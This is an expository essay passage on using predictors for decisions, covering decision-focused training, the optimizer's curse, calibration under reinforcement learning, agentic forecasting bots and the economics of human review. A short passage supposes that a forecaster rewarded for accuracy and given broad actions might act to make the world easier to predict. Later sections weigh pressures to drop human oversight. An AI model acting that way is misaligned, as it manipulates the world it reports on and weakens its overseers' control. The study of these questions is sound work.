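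Now suppose the model wrongly fixes the standard deviation at 5. Separate training still finds the right average, 3, and the shop orders 3 + 0.97 × 5, or about 7.8 units. Integrated training can't change the standard deviation either, but it can lower the average to compensate. If this were the shop's only product, training would lower the average to about −0.9 units. The shop would then order exactly the right amount, but the same model would be useless for forecasting next month's sales, because it would predict that customers return more than they buy.

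In the experiment, five products share one adjustable number, so no setting corrects every order. Integrated training still beat separate training when the model was badly wrong, but the regret of both stopped falling as data accumulated. Both did worse than a third method, which used no model of demand and picked the order that would have cost least on past data.

Taken literally, the 2023 theory implies that even the smallest model error gives integrated training the advantage. This is a problem in practice because every real model is at least slightly wrong. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) replaced this sudden switch with a gradual one. They measured misspecification by how much worse the decisions are with the most accurate version of the model than with the version that produces the best decisions.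 Integrated training does better when that gap is large, but separate training can be safer when the model is nearly right, because it has a lower risk of very large regret.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that the ranking of the methods depends on how large the model's error is relative to the noise in the data. When the error is relatively large, integrated training again beats separate training, and the method with no model beats both. More data reduce the noise in the estimates, so a rigid model that was good enough for 50 observations may be much too crude for 50,000.

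But a builder with 50,000 observations can use a more flexible model. The random forest caught up with SPO+ because it was flexible enough to fit the true costs once it had enough examples. The case for integrated training is therefore strongest where the predictor has to be simple, perhaps because people need to inspect it or data are scarce. The case is weaker for large neural networks with plenty of data, though these can still be badly wrong in conditions that their training data didn't cover.

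Hu and colleagues also argue that many decision systems only support a human decision, and that the user can judge a separately trained predictor's forecast and apply it as she sees fit. She could hardly do that with a forecast of negative demand, which a predictor trained for decisions may produce.

### Models that predict only value

The same trade-off appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. An agent can plan with a world model that leaves out details of the world, as long as the model predicts how much reward each action will bring and how good the resulting situation will be. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues formalized this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

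Let *v* be a function that gives the worth of every state, and let π be a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A planner repeatedly calculates

$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi} v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \right]$$

The value of state *s* is the immediate reward *r* plus the average value of the next state *s′*, multiplied by γ so that later rewards count less. A learned model is value-equivalent to the real world if this calculation gives the same result with the model as with the real world for every policy and every value function in some chosen set, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

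Suppose a door leads to a red room half the time and a blue room otherwise, and both rooms have a value of 5. A model that always predicts the red room still gives the correct expected value, 5, so it is value-equivalent to the true model. If the agent later receives a new goal that gives red a value of 10 and blue a value of 0, the model will predict 10 when the correct value is still 5. Grimm and colleagues proved that as the chosen set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are value-equivalent, until only the true one is left. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which only an agent with a wide range of long-term goals has to learn an accurate world model.

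Value equivalence works well in practice. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a model that predicts only rewards, the value of positions and which moves to consider, so it didn't have to reconstruct the board or screen. It played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without being given the rules to plan with, and achieved the best results up to then on a collection of 57 Atari games.

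In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model couldn't reliably evaluate policies unlike the ones MuZero had followed in training, which limited how much extra planning could improve its play. For anyone hoping to extract the predictor from the agent and query it, this is a worse problem than locating it, because its predictions may not be useful for courses of action that the agent never considered.

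### Accurate forecasts of the wrong thing

Accuracy also doesn't help when the predictor forecasts a quantity that doesn't bear on the choice. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) considers a college that wants to keep students from dropping out. Some students need money and others need tutoring in mathematics. Midterm grades may predict very well who will leave without indicating which kind of help would keep them.

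A version of their model with 1,600 students shows the size of the gap. A quarter of the students lack money and a quarter lack the mathematics, independently of each other, and a student with either problem will leave. So 700 students will leave: 300 who lack only money, 300 who lack only mathematics and 100 who lack both. The college can give each student one kind of help.

Suppose the college has a perfect forecast of who will leave. It can tutor all 700 leavers, which saves the 300 whose only problem is mathematics. Now suppose it instead has a test that finds students who have the money but lack the mathematics. It tutors 300 students and saves them all, even though the test predicts dropping out poorly, missing 400 of the 700 leavers. If tutoring a student costs 0.3 times the value of keeping one, the net gain is 300 − 210 = 90 with the perfect forecast and 300 − 90 = 210 with the test.

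Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model, predicting the outcome is the best basis for action only if a single action is decisive. The college can fix this without an agent by using a predictor like Karnofsky's two-line forecaster, which could compare a student's prospects with tutoring to those with a grant.

Improving a predictor, whether for accuracy or for decisions, is sometimes a poor investment. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2024) compares it with expanding the programme that uses the predictor. In his simplest model, the marginal gain from reaching more people is γ/α times the marginal gain from predicting better. γ² is the share of the variation in people's benefit that the predictor explains, and α is the share of people the programme can reach. If the predictor explains only 4% of the variation and the programme reaches 2% of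 people, the ratio is 0.2/0.02 = 10, so the money is better spent on expansion unless expansion costs ten times as much. The result applies to help that benefits most people, such as vaccines, and Perdomo warns against using it where treatment can cause harm.

### Why search punishes errors

A predictor can be accurate enough for a person who compares a few options and still mislead a planner that compares thousands. Suppose every available action is really worth 0, the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the planner picks the action with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 1.5 when the planner compares 10 actions, 2.5 when it compares 100 and 3.2 when it compares 1,000. It rises because comparing more actions gives the planner more chances to find a large overestimate.

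James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The bias comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate, even though each estimate here is right on average. A person who compares three such options also faces it, but the average overestimate is only about 0.85.

Search still helps when some actions really are better than others. If true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 actions appears to be worth about 4.6 and is really worth about 2.3, so the planner finds a good action but overestimates its value by a factor of about two.

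Rare, large errors do more damage. A predictor might be exactly right about 999 plans, none worth more than 5, but overrate one worthless plan by 10. Its average error is only 0.01, yet a planner that picks the highest-rated plan will choose the worthless one every time. A person who asks about ten plans picked at random has a 1% chance of asking about that plan.

A predictor inside a planner needs a kind of accuracy that an average score doesn't measure, and so does a planning oracle. Decision-focused training helps because the planner's mistakes count directly towards the loss. If the planner picks an overrated plan during training, the predictor's estimate for that plan is corrected. But training corrects estimates only for the plans that rank highest during training, and a different goal or a longer search will bring other plans to the top.

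The usual statistical remedy is to trust uncertain estimates less. Suppose actions are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One action has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2, and another an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5. The correction multiplies each estimate by

$$\frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

The first estimate shrinks to 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and the second to 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4, so the planner should take the second action. This only works if the predictor's reported uncertainty is accurate.

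### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure, calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, so an error of 0.1 means its confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average.

Language models go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next piece of text, and developers grade these predictions with a scoring rule, a formula that compares a probability forecast with the outcome. A good scoring rule gives honest probabilities the best expected grade, so this stage encourages calibration. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people like or that pass a check. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, expressing doubt doesn't increase the model's reward.

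OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence of harm to calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.007 after the first stage of training to 0.074 after the later training. The later training involved more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

In some cases, training on human preferences seems to distort a model's information about uncertainty without destroying it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that they could largely restore the calibration of a model trained this way with a single adjustment that flattened all its probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that when such models stated their confidence in words or numbers, it was often much better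 calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers.

Developers can also put the scoring rule back into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a common scoring rule. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, whereas claiming 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. No other figure earns more.

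Without the first *y* in the formula, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and assigning it 0% confidence.

On questions that require combining facts from several articles, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed certainty every time. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error fell to 0.03. On other sets of questions, ordinary training worsened calibration and the new reward improved it. The poor calibration therefore seems to come more from what developers reward than from reinforcement learning itself.

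Turtel, Franklin and colleagues applied a similar idea to real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on about 110,000 forecasting questions and rewarded its forecasts according to what happened. The average of seven of its forecasts per question matched the accuracy of o1, a much stronger general model that OpenAI had released the year before, and was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.042. A simple betting rule would have made a profit of $127 using the small model's forecasts and $92 using o1's, even though the small model's training had rewarded only its forecasts.

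## How taking actions improves prediction

Even a system scored only on its forecasts may do better if it can act, for instance by choosing what to look up before it answers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen generalizes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The more familiar argument against tool AIs is economic, since waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. Gwern argues that agents will also be better at prediction, so a designer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to build one, even though a standalone predictor is simpler.

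### From attention to experiments

Gwern's definition of an action includes anything a system does in the outside world and any choice it makes about its own computing, data or design. The smallest such choice is which parts of the input to focus on. For example, a network translating a long sentence can give most weight to the few words relevant to the next word of the translation. This mechanism, called attention, has greatly improved translation and image recognition.

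A network can also control how long it computes. It repeats a calculation until the answer seems good enough, so a hard question gets more passes than an easy one. If training rewarded accuracy alone, the network would use every available pass on every question, so designers subtract a small penalty from the reward for each pass.

One way to act during training is to choose which examples to learn from. A network that already recognises dogs will learn little from another thousand pictures of them, but it may learn a lot from a few pictures of the cats it gets wrong. A separate program can also choose the network's design by trying different numbers of layers and comparing the results.

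Actions in the outside world, such as experiments, can also improve prediction. Researchers who check a clinical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern's other example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that no human game contained. Records of expert play have gaps because experts avoid terrible moves, and a network trained only on those records can go badly wrong when an opponent makes one.

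Much of this is compatible with a standalone predictor. Attention is arithmetic inside the network, and a language model that only answers questions uses it for every word. An automated search can design a network that then only predicts. AlphaGo played against itself during training, but its owners could have used the finished network just to rate positions for human players. These examples show that making choices helps produce a good predictor, but not that the predictor has to be an agent when people use it. The argument for an agent is stronger when the system needs information that nobody has collected yet.

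### Ten labels or a thousand

In active learning, a system chooses which data to learn from. The standard example is finding a threshold. Suppose a part cracks above some unknown pressure between 0 and 1, and each test gives one label, "cracked" or "intact". An engineer wants to know the threshold to within 0.001.

A learner that chooses its tests starts at 0.5. If the part stays intact, the threshold must be higher, so the next test is at 0.75. If the part cracks there, the next is at 0.625. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so the range is 2⁻ⁿ wide after *n* tests. Ten tests are enough, because 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024, just under 0.001.

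Suppose someone picks the pressures at random instead. After *n* tests, the nearest tested pressure on each side of the threshold is about 1/*n* away on average, so the same precision takes on the order of 1,000 tests. Finding the threshold to within a millionth takes 20 tests if the learner chooses the pressures and about a million if they are random. In general, the number of tests needed for a precision of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them and 1/ε when they are random. Gwern takes these rates from a 2010 survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles.

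Careful planning can't replace choosing as you go. If the engineer fixes all the tests in advance and spaces them evenly, she still needs 999 of them to get the range down to 0.001. The saving comes from seeing each result before picking the next test, so nobody can give a predictor the same advantage by handing it one well-designed dataset. (The engineer could get the full saving by running each test herself as the program suggests it.)

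A hundredfold saving is unusual, though. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, each test provides only about 0.12 bits of information instead of 1, and even an ideal learner needs more than 80 tests on average. In some noisy problems, choosing which data to collect doesn't help at all. Estimating a candidate's support with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 randomly chosen voters, and if the pollster knows nothing that distinguishes one voter from another, it doesn't matter whom she calls next. Gwern's figure is a gain of 50% or more for experiments that concentrate on the quantities hardest to estimate instead of splitting the sample evenly.

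Having many dimensions can also remove the advantage of choosing what to test. A machine with 20 on-off switches has about a million settings. If exactly one setting makes it fail, and the other results give no hint which, finding it takes about half a million tests on average, whether the learner picks the order or draws settings at random without repeats. Problems with more structure are easier. In one idealised case that Settles describes, the number of labels needed when the learner chooses which examples to label grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

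Finally, choosing which data to collect matters less when plenty is already stored. A factory's records of a million past tests, spread over the whole range of pressures, are enough to locate the threshold very precisely. Language models start with an enormous amount of text, but it ends at a certain date, and a forecast about next month often depends on what happened last week.

### The superset proof

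Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decide to do nothing except answer, so it can do anything a tool can do. Let *T* be the set of behaviours open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V* the average accuracy that a behaviour π achieves. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

This is correct, because adding options can't lower the maximum. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, which could be equally good, and training doesn't reliably find either.

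Gwern says his argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help and, where they do help, looks far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. He also concedes that agents are harder to build, can take much more computation to train and may need more data.

Meeting those conditions can take a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster can take any of 20 kinds of research step, only one of which is useful, and has to try each on 100 questions to find out which one. That takes 2,000 questions, most of them spent on steps that waste time or turn up misleading material. A developer with 300 resolved questions would probably do better to write the useful step into the program or leave research out.

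With enough training, a model can learn to search less. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) built a training environment from more than 2,100 resolved questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They let a language model search the web before each forecast and rewarded it using the Brier score. During training, its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per run, while its calibration improved by 30–40%. So the model at first searched more than it needed to. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out unnecessary searching only for an agent that has already learned the best behaviour.

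An agent's untrained habits can make its forecasts worse. *RAP* (2026) tested how well language-model agents can identify where researchers' attention is now and predict where it will shift. Searching helped the agents less with predicting the shift than with identifying the present state. Three of the models made less accurate forecasts when given the record of an investigation into the present state. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), concludes that greater agency lets a system adapt but is not by itself evidence that its forecasts are more accurate.

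### Acting to answer and acting on the world

In this argument, "action" covers both steps that can serve only to answer the question, such as searches, calculations and database queries, and steps that serve a goal in the world, such as steering a car or placing a trade. The superset proof does not distinguish between them, but most of Gwern's evidence about accuracy concerns actions taken to learn or compute something. A designer could accept all of that evidence and give a system every available research tool, but no way to carry out a plan.

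The computer scientist Kevin Murphy built a forecasting system much like this. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) runs a language model in a loop of at most ten steps. At each step the model updates a probability and a short summary of the evidence, then picks an action from a fixed list. It can search the web, read a page, fetch a data series or submit its forecast.

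One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model's first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, and it lowered its estimate from 50% to 5%. It then read about the president's executive order and Google's change to its maps, and raised the estimate to 65%, where it stayed for seven more steps. On the last step, the model submitted 28% without searching again, having put together hints from earlier searches that WorldAtlas used fixed images that someone would have to redraw by hand. The name didn't appear in time, so this reasoning improved the forecast. In the other four runs, the model missed the point about the images, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

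Strictly speaking, a program like this is a small agent rather than a standalone predictor, since part of it chooses actions with the goal of producing a good answer. Karnofsky denied that an oracle has an implicit goal, but he made an exception for programs that gather their own data, as a research loop does.

The list of actions mostly determines how far that moves an oracle towards the agents people worry about. Murphy's loop can read things and then has to stop. If its designer added "run any program" or "send an email" to the list, the loop could do far more without any change to its code, and a system rewarded for accuracy might then find ways to make the world easier to predict. The limit on steps matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a commercial forecaster from the startup FutureSearch that deployed three subagents and read 16 websites within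 two minutes. All of this activity went into answering one question, and after five minutes the forecaster put the chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040 at 7%.

Experiments are harder to classify. Observation alone can't establish which of two linked dials drives the other, so somebody has to turn one. The system could turn it itself, or ask a person to do it and wait for the result. Asking is slower, but it gets the same information and lets the person refuse.

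### What search adds to a forecast

The clearest evidence on the effect of letting a model choose its own searches comes from an experiment at the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared three arrangements on questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. In the first, the language model had no search. In the second, a fixed procedure had it write three queries and then gave it the results. In the third, the model decided what to search for and could follow up on what it found. The experiment used two search providers and measured the Brier score, for which lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

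| | No search | Fixed search | Search chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 0.1230 | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
| Provider B | 0.1230 | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |

Letting the model choose its own searches improved the score, lowering it by about 0.0034 with either provider. This supports Gwern's argument, but the gain is modest, and a fixed search with the better provider beat a free search with the worse one. The events had already happened, so a search could reveal the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results did, and removing every suspect forecast barely changed the score.

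They then ran the system on live markets in August 2025, where no leak was possible. On the 64 markets that closed in time, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, which is far worse than always predicting 50%. The market prices scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to tell whether the system with search was better. This is strong evidence that a forecaster needs recent news, but weaker evidence that it needs to find the news itself, because nobody tested how well the model would have done if a person had pasted in the day's articles.

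Other people's research, as reflected in a market price, can partly replace the model's own. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, the model scored 0.116 alone, 0.103 when told the market price and 0.085 when it could search without seeing the price (lower is better). Seeing the price therefore improved the score about 42% as much as searching did. With both, the model scored 0.075, while the market price itself, used as the forecast, scored 0.096.

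Murphy found a similar pattern in a test on past questions. He compared his system with a baseline that used no language model and repeated the market price, or the historical frequency where no market existed. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, his system scored 73.3 and the baseline 69.9. The gain was clear on questions about data series, such as share prices, but on market questions it was small enough to be due to chance.

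The source of the evidence can matter more than the model that reads it. Every two days, *ForecastGym* (2026) saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 market questions that were still open. Once the outcomes were known, it gave the saved results to different models. Switching the service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. Every model did worse than the market. The models couldn't choose their searches, so better evidence made a large difference without any extra agency.

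Bots that do multi-step research have only recently begun to win forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, enters its own bots, which give a language model a news summary and a single prompt. One of these came first in the early 2025 tournament, and another came second in the next one. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them made the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel, including news searches and programs that opened the web pages needed to settle each question. Metaculus cautions against treating any part of this design as the reason it won. The bot also averaged several forecasts, which can improve accuracy by itself.

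An earlier review of the platform's tournaments, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), found that in autumn 2025 the five best bots with research and other additions scored 5 to 11 points more per question than a plain version of the same model. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the additions raised scores by about as much as six to twelve months of model improvement. Bots that used more sources of research also tended to score higher, but people who add a second source probably take more care over everything else too.

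### Against human forecasters

In the same spring tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast and scored the teams against each other, with zero meaning a draw. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

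AI systems do slightly better on ForecastBench. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The leading system, from the startup Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, filters it and passes it to several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

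The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The Institute adjusts for the gap statistically but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a snapshot of past human performance. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different problem: none of the 527 human and machine forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten the market prices they were given, after correction for the number of tests. If AI systems match superforecasters on those questions, this may mainly show that both can use the market prices they are given.

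On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and bots, for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot. He estimated that he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Like its rivals, it was built on the general language models behind other AI products and wasn't trained on data about each question. The newspaper doesn't explain how the bot does its research, so we can't tell from its win how much an elaborate loop contributes.

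The Cup also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably favours a program that can recheck every question each day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. But he thinks the machines' main advantage is their capacity for research, and writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

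Nearly all these results are about what *will* happen rather than what would happen *if* someone took a particular action. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters on such questions. More searching may help, but some answers won't be in any document until someone runs the experiment.

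## The cost of keeping a human between prediction and action

Even when a forecaster does its own research, a person still has to decide what to do about the forecast and then do it. Involving that person takes time and money, but they may catch a bad forecast before it does harm. A designer who keeps a predictor standalone accepts the delay and expense in exchange for this check, whose value changes as the predictor improves.

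### How much a reviewer slows things down

In an insurance office, a program takes ten minutes to assess a claim and a clerk takes ten more to check the result. Working on one claim at a time, they finish three an hour. If the program became instantaneous, they would finish six. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general limit. If the person's part takes up a share *h* of the time for each case, and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

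$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With *h* = 0.5 this never exceeds 2, however large *s* gets.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Gwern points out that if a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program could make the firm more than twice as fast.

The law also implies that removing the person speeds up the work more as the machine gets faster. At the start, removing the clerk would double the office's speed. Once the program needs only one minute, the clerk accounts for ten of the eleven minutes, and removing her would make the office eleven times as fast. By then, Gwern argues, it may be worth replacing her with a machine that is worse in many ways but cheaper or faster.

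Hiring more clerks solves part of this problem. The program can assess new claims while clerks check earlier ones, and ten clerks could check 60 claims an hour. Each review would still take ten minutes, though. That delay hardly matters to a claimant who expects an answer next week, but it rules out human review in fast trading.

Acting on predictions without human review is also risky. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a firm that can't have many people in its trading loop will struggle to find the fault before losses grow large.

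### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a review costs $3 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, each review prevents 0.006 errors on average. It pays for itself when an error costs more than 3/0.006 = $500. In general, review pays when

$$L > \frac{c}{p\,q}$$

where *L* is the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review, *p* the error rate and *q* the share of errors the reviewer catches. If engineers improve the predictor until it is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the threshold rises to $5,000. The reviewer is as good as before but has a tenth as many errors to find, so a better predictor weakens the case for checking it.

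The formula overstates the value of review because it ignores the correct forecasts that a reviewer will sometimes overturn. If that mistake costs as much as any other, then at an error rate of 0.1%, review does more harm than good once the reviewer overturns more than about 6 in every 10,000 correct forecasts. Reviewers may also lose their skill once they rarely need it, as Gwern says of drivers who follow GPS directions. If they caught only 20% of errors, the threshold would rise to $15,000.

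Gwern doubts that airline pilots who oversee autopilots make flying safer, since human error now causes most accidents. The share of accidents caused by human error is weak evidence for this, because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent.

Review can become worthwhile again if the reviewer concentrates on the forecasts most likely to be wrong. Suppose the predictor flags the 5% of cases it is least certain about, and these contain 80% of its errors. With an overall error rate of 0.1%, the rate among flagged cases is 1.6%, so reviewing them pays when an error costs more than about $310. Reviewing the rest pays only when an error costs more than about $24,000. The office would also save time. If the program takes a minute per claim and the clerk checks one claim in twenty, the average claim takes 1.5 minutes instead of 11. But these gains depend on the predictor's stated confidence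 being reliable, and some kinds of training make it less reliable.

The size of the worst errors also matters. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 and the other costs $10 million, the average loss per error is about $10,100. Review then pays even at an error rate of 0.1%, provided the reviewer is as likely to catch the expensive error as a cheap one.

### Why most software doesn't ask

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that most software acts without asking people because their advice usually costs too much or adds too little. Factories, for example, use robots that move themselves rather than bracelets whose blinking lights tell workers how to move. He added that the programs that do consult people are the ones people notice. He thought programs relied on human advice mainly where people could still do something the programs couldn't. In some theorem-proving software, the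 person acts as the oracle and suggests a route to a proof, which the program then follows.

Karnofsky had written to Tallinn in June 2011 that pretty much all software was designed as a partner to humans, and that people didn't connect it to anything that acts until they were very confident this was safe. His view is closer to Yudkowsky's than it seems, because a program seems safe to leave alone when its errors are rare or do little harm, and reviewing its output is then no longer worth the effort. They disagreed more about whether the builders of a very powerful system would wait until they had good reason for such confidence.

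Gwern's economic case starts with the claim that customers would rather arrive at their destination than receive excellent directions, and would rather have the profit than advice on which stock to buy. This is persuasive for chores, where the customer knows what a good result looks like, but less so for choosing a house, because many buyers only find out what they want by looking at the options.

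Competition could lead even an owner who prefers human review to drop it. Tallinn raised this point when he asked about rival groups, each trying to cut the time its system spends idle. Suppose two systems get 1% better with every cycle of work, but one spends half its time waiting for a person. By the time the system that doesn't wait has completed 200 cycles and is 7.3 times as good as at the start, the other has completed 100 and is 2.7 times as good.

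Karnofsky expected whichever group started first to win outright. He imagined it having at least a week's head start, which he thought would be plenty. A week leaves time for people to read plans, but if several groups were only hours apart, Tallinn's worry would be much harder to dismiss.

Review can also weaken because there's too much to review. Gwern's example is the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. He saw signs that operational pressure was turning the overseers into rubber stamps.

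### A goal shared between person and machine

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that people want AI to help them reach their goals, but argues that this requires only that the person and the machine together pursue a goal, not that the machine pursue one by itself. In his example, a person decides each day what the system should do, and the system plans and acts only for that day. Only the person has long-term aims, and if she drops one project for another, the system does too.

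This arrangement avoids most of the delay. If the person spends ten minutes giving instructions for eight hours of work, she accounts for about 2% of the time, so the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law would be nearly fifty times instead of two. The system is still an agent, though, because nobody reviews its actions during the day.

Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, and thinks that very powerful planning over even a single day probably wouldn't be. He also concedes that if the machine were much more intelligent than the person, it would probably be best to leave most or all decisions to it, and it could then look mostly goal-directed. His argument is therefore strongest for systems that are very capable but still benefit from a person's direction. For those systems, there is economic pressure to delegate the day's work, but much less to delegate the choice of goals.

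### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) study the work a forecast leaves to people. They define "judgment" as working out what each action would be worth in each situation. This takes time and effort, and they assume it requires a human.

One of their examples is credit card fraud. Suppose a program gives a payment a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If approving a fraud costs the bank $500 and refusing an honest customer costs $20, the bank should refuse any payment whose chance of fraud is above 20/520, or about 4%, including this one. But if refused customers often move to another bank, so that refusing an honest one costs $200, the cut-off rises to 200/700, or about 29%, and the bank should approve the payment. Even if the 10% is accurate, the bank needs judgement to work out what refusing an honest customer costs.

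A small version of their model shows how prediction and judgement combine. The world is in one of two states, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. A safe action always pays 6. A risky action pays either 10 or 0 in each state, with both equally likely until someone works out which. If working this out costs nothing, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Nobody works out the payoffs | Someone works out the payoffs |
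|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 6 | 7 |
| Perfect forecast of the state | 6 | 8 |

A perfect forecast alone does not raise the average payoff, because the risky action still averages 5 in whichever state is coming and the safe action remains the better choice. Judgement alone helps a quarter of the time, when the risky action is best in both states. With both, the decision-maker can take the risky action whenever it is best in the coming state, which is half the time. Judgement therefore adds 1 to the average payoff without a forecast and 2 with one.

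The relation between prediction and judgement changes once the delay from thinking reduces the payoff. If thinking about each state uses up 15% of the payoff, it is worthwhile only with a forecast, because without one some of the effort goes into a state that never arises. If the loss is already small, reducing it further helps less with a forecast. Cutting it from 3% to nothing adds about 0.33 to the average payoff without a forecast but 0.24 with one, because the forecast has already removed some of the thinking. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result that prediction and judgement are complements when judgement is hard and substitutes when it is easy.

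Better forecasts can thus make people more valuable, which favours a standalone predictor, but only while a person has to supply the judgement each time. Once somebody can specify the best action for every situation, a program can take that action. Agrawal and colleagues explain self-driving cars this way.

They speculate that people will keep deciding the cases between the common and the rarest, which a machine can predict but for which nobody has yet worked out the best response. A program can handle the common cases because the right response is known, and the rarest, where no precise forecast is possible, by following a default rule. Programmers could then study people's decisions in the middle cases and automate some of them too.

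### How well people and machines decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The three conditions roughly match having no predictor, letting the AI decide, and giving a person a standalone predictor.

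The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

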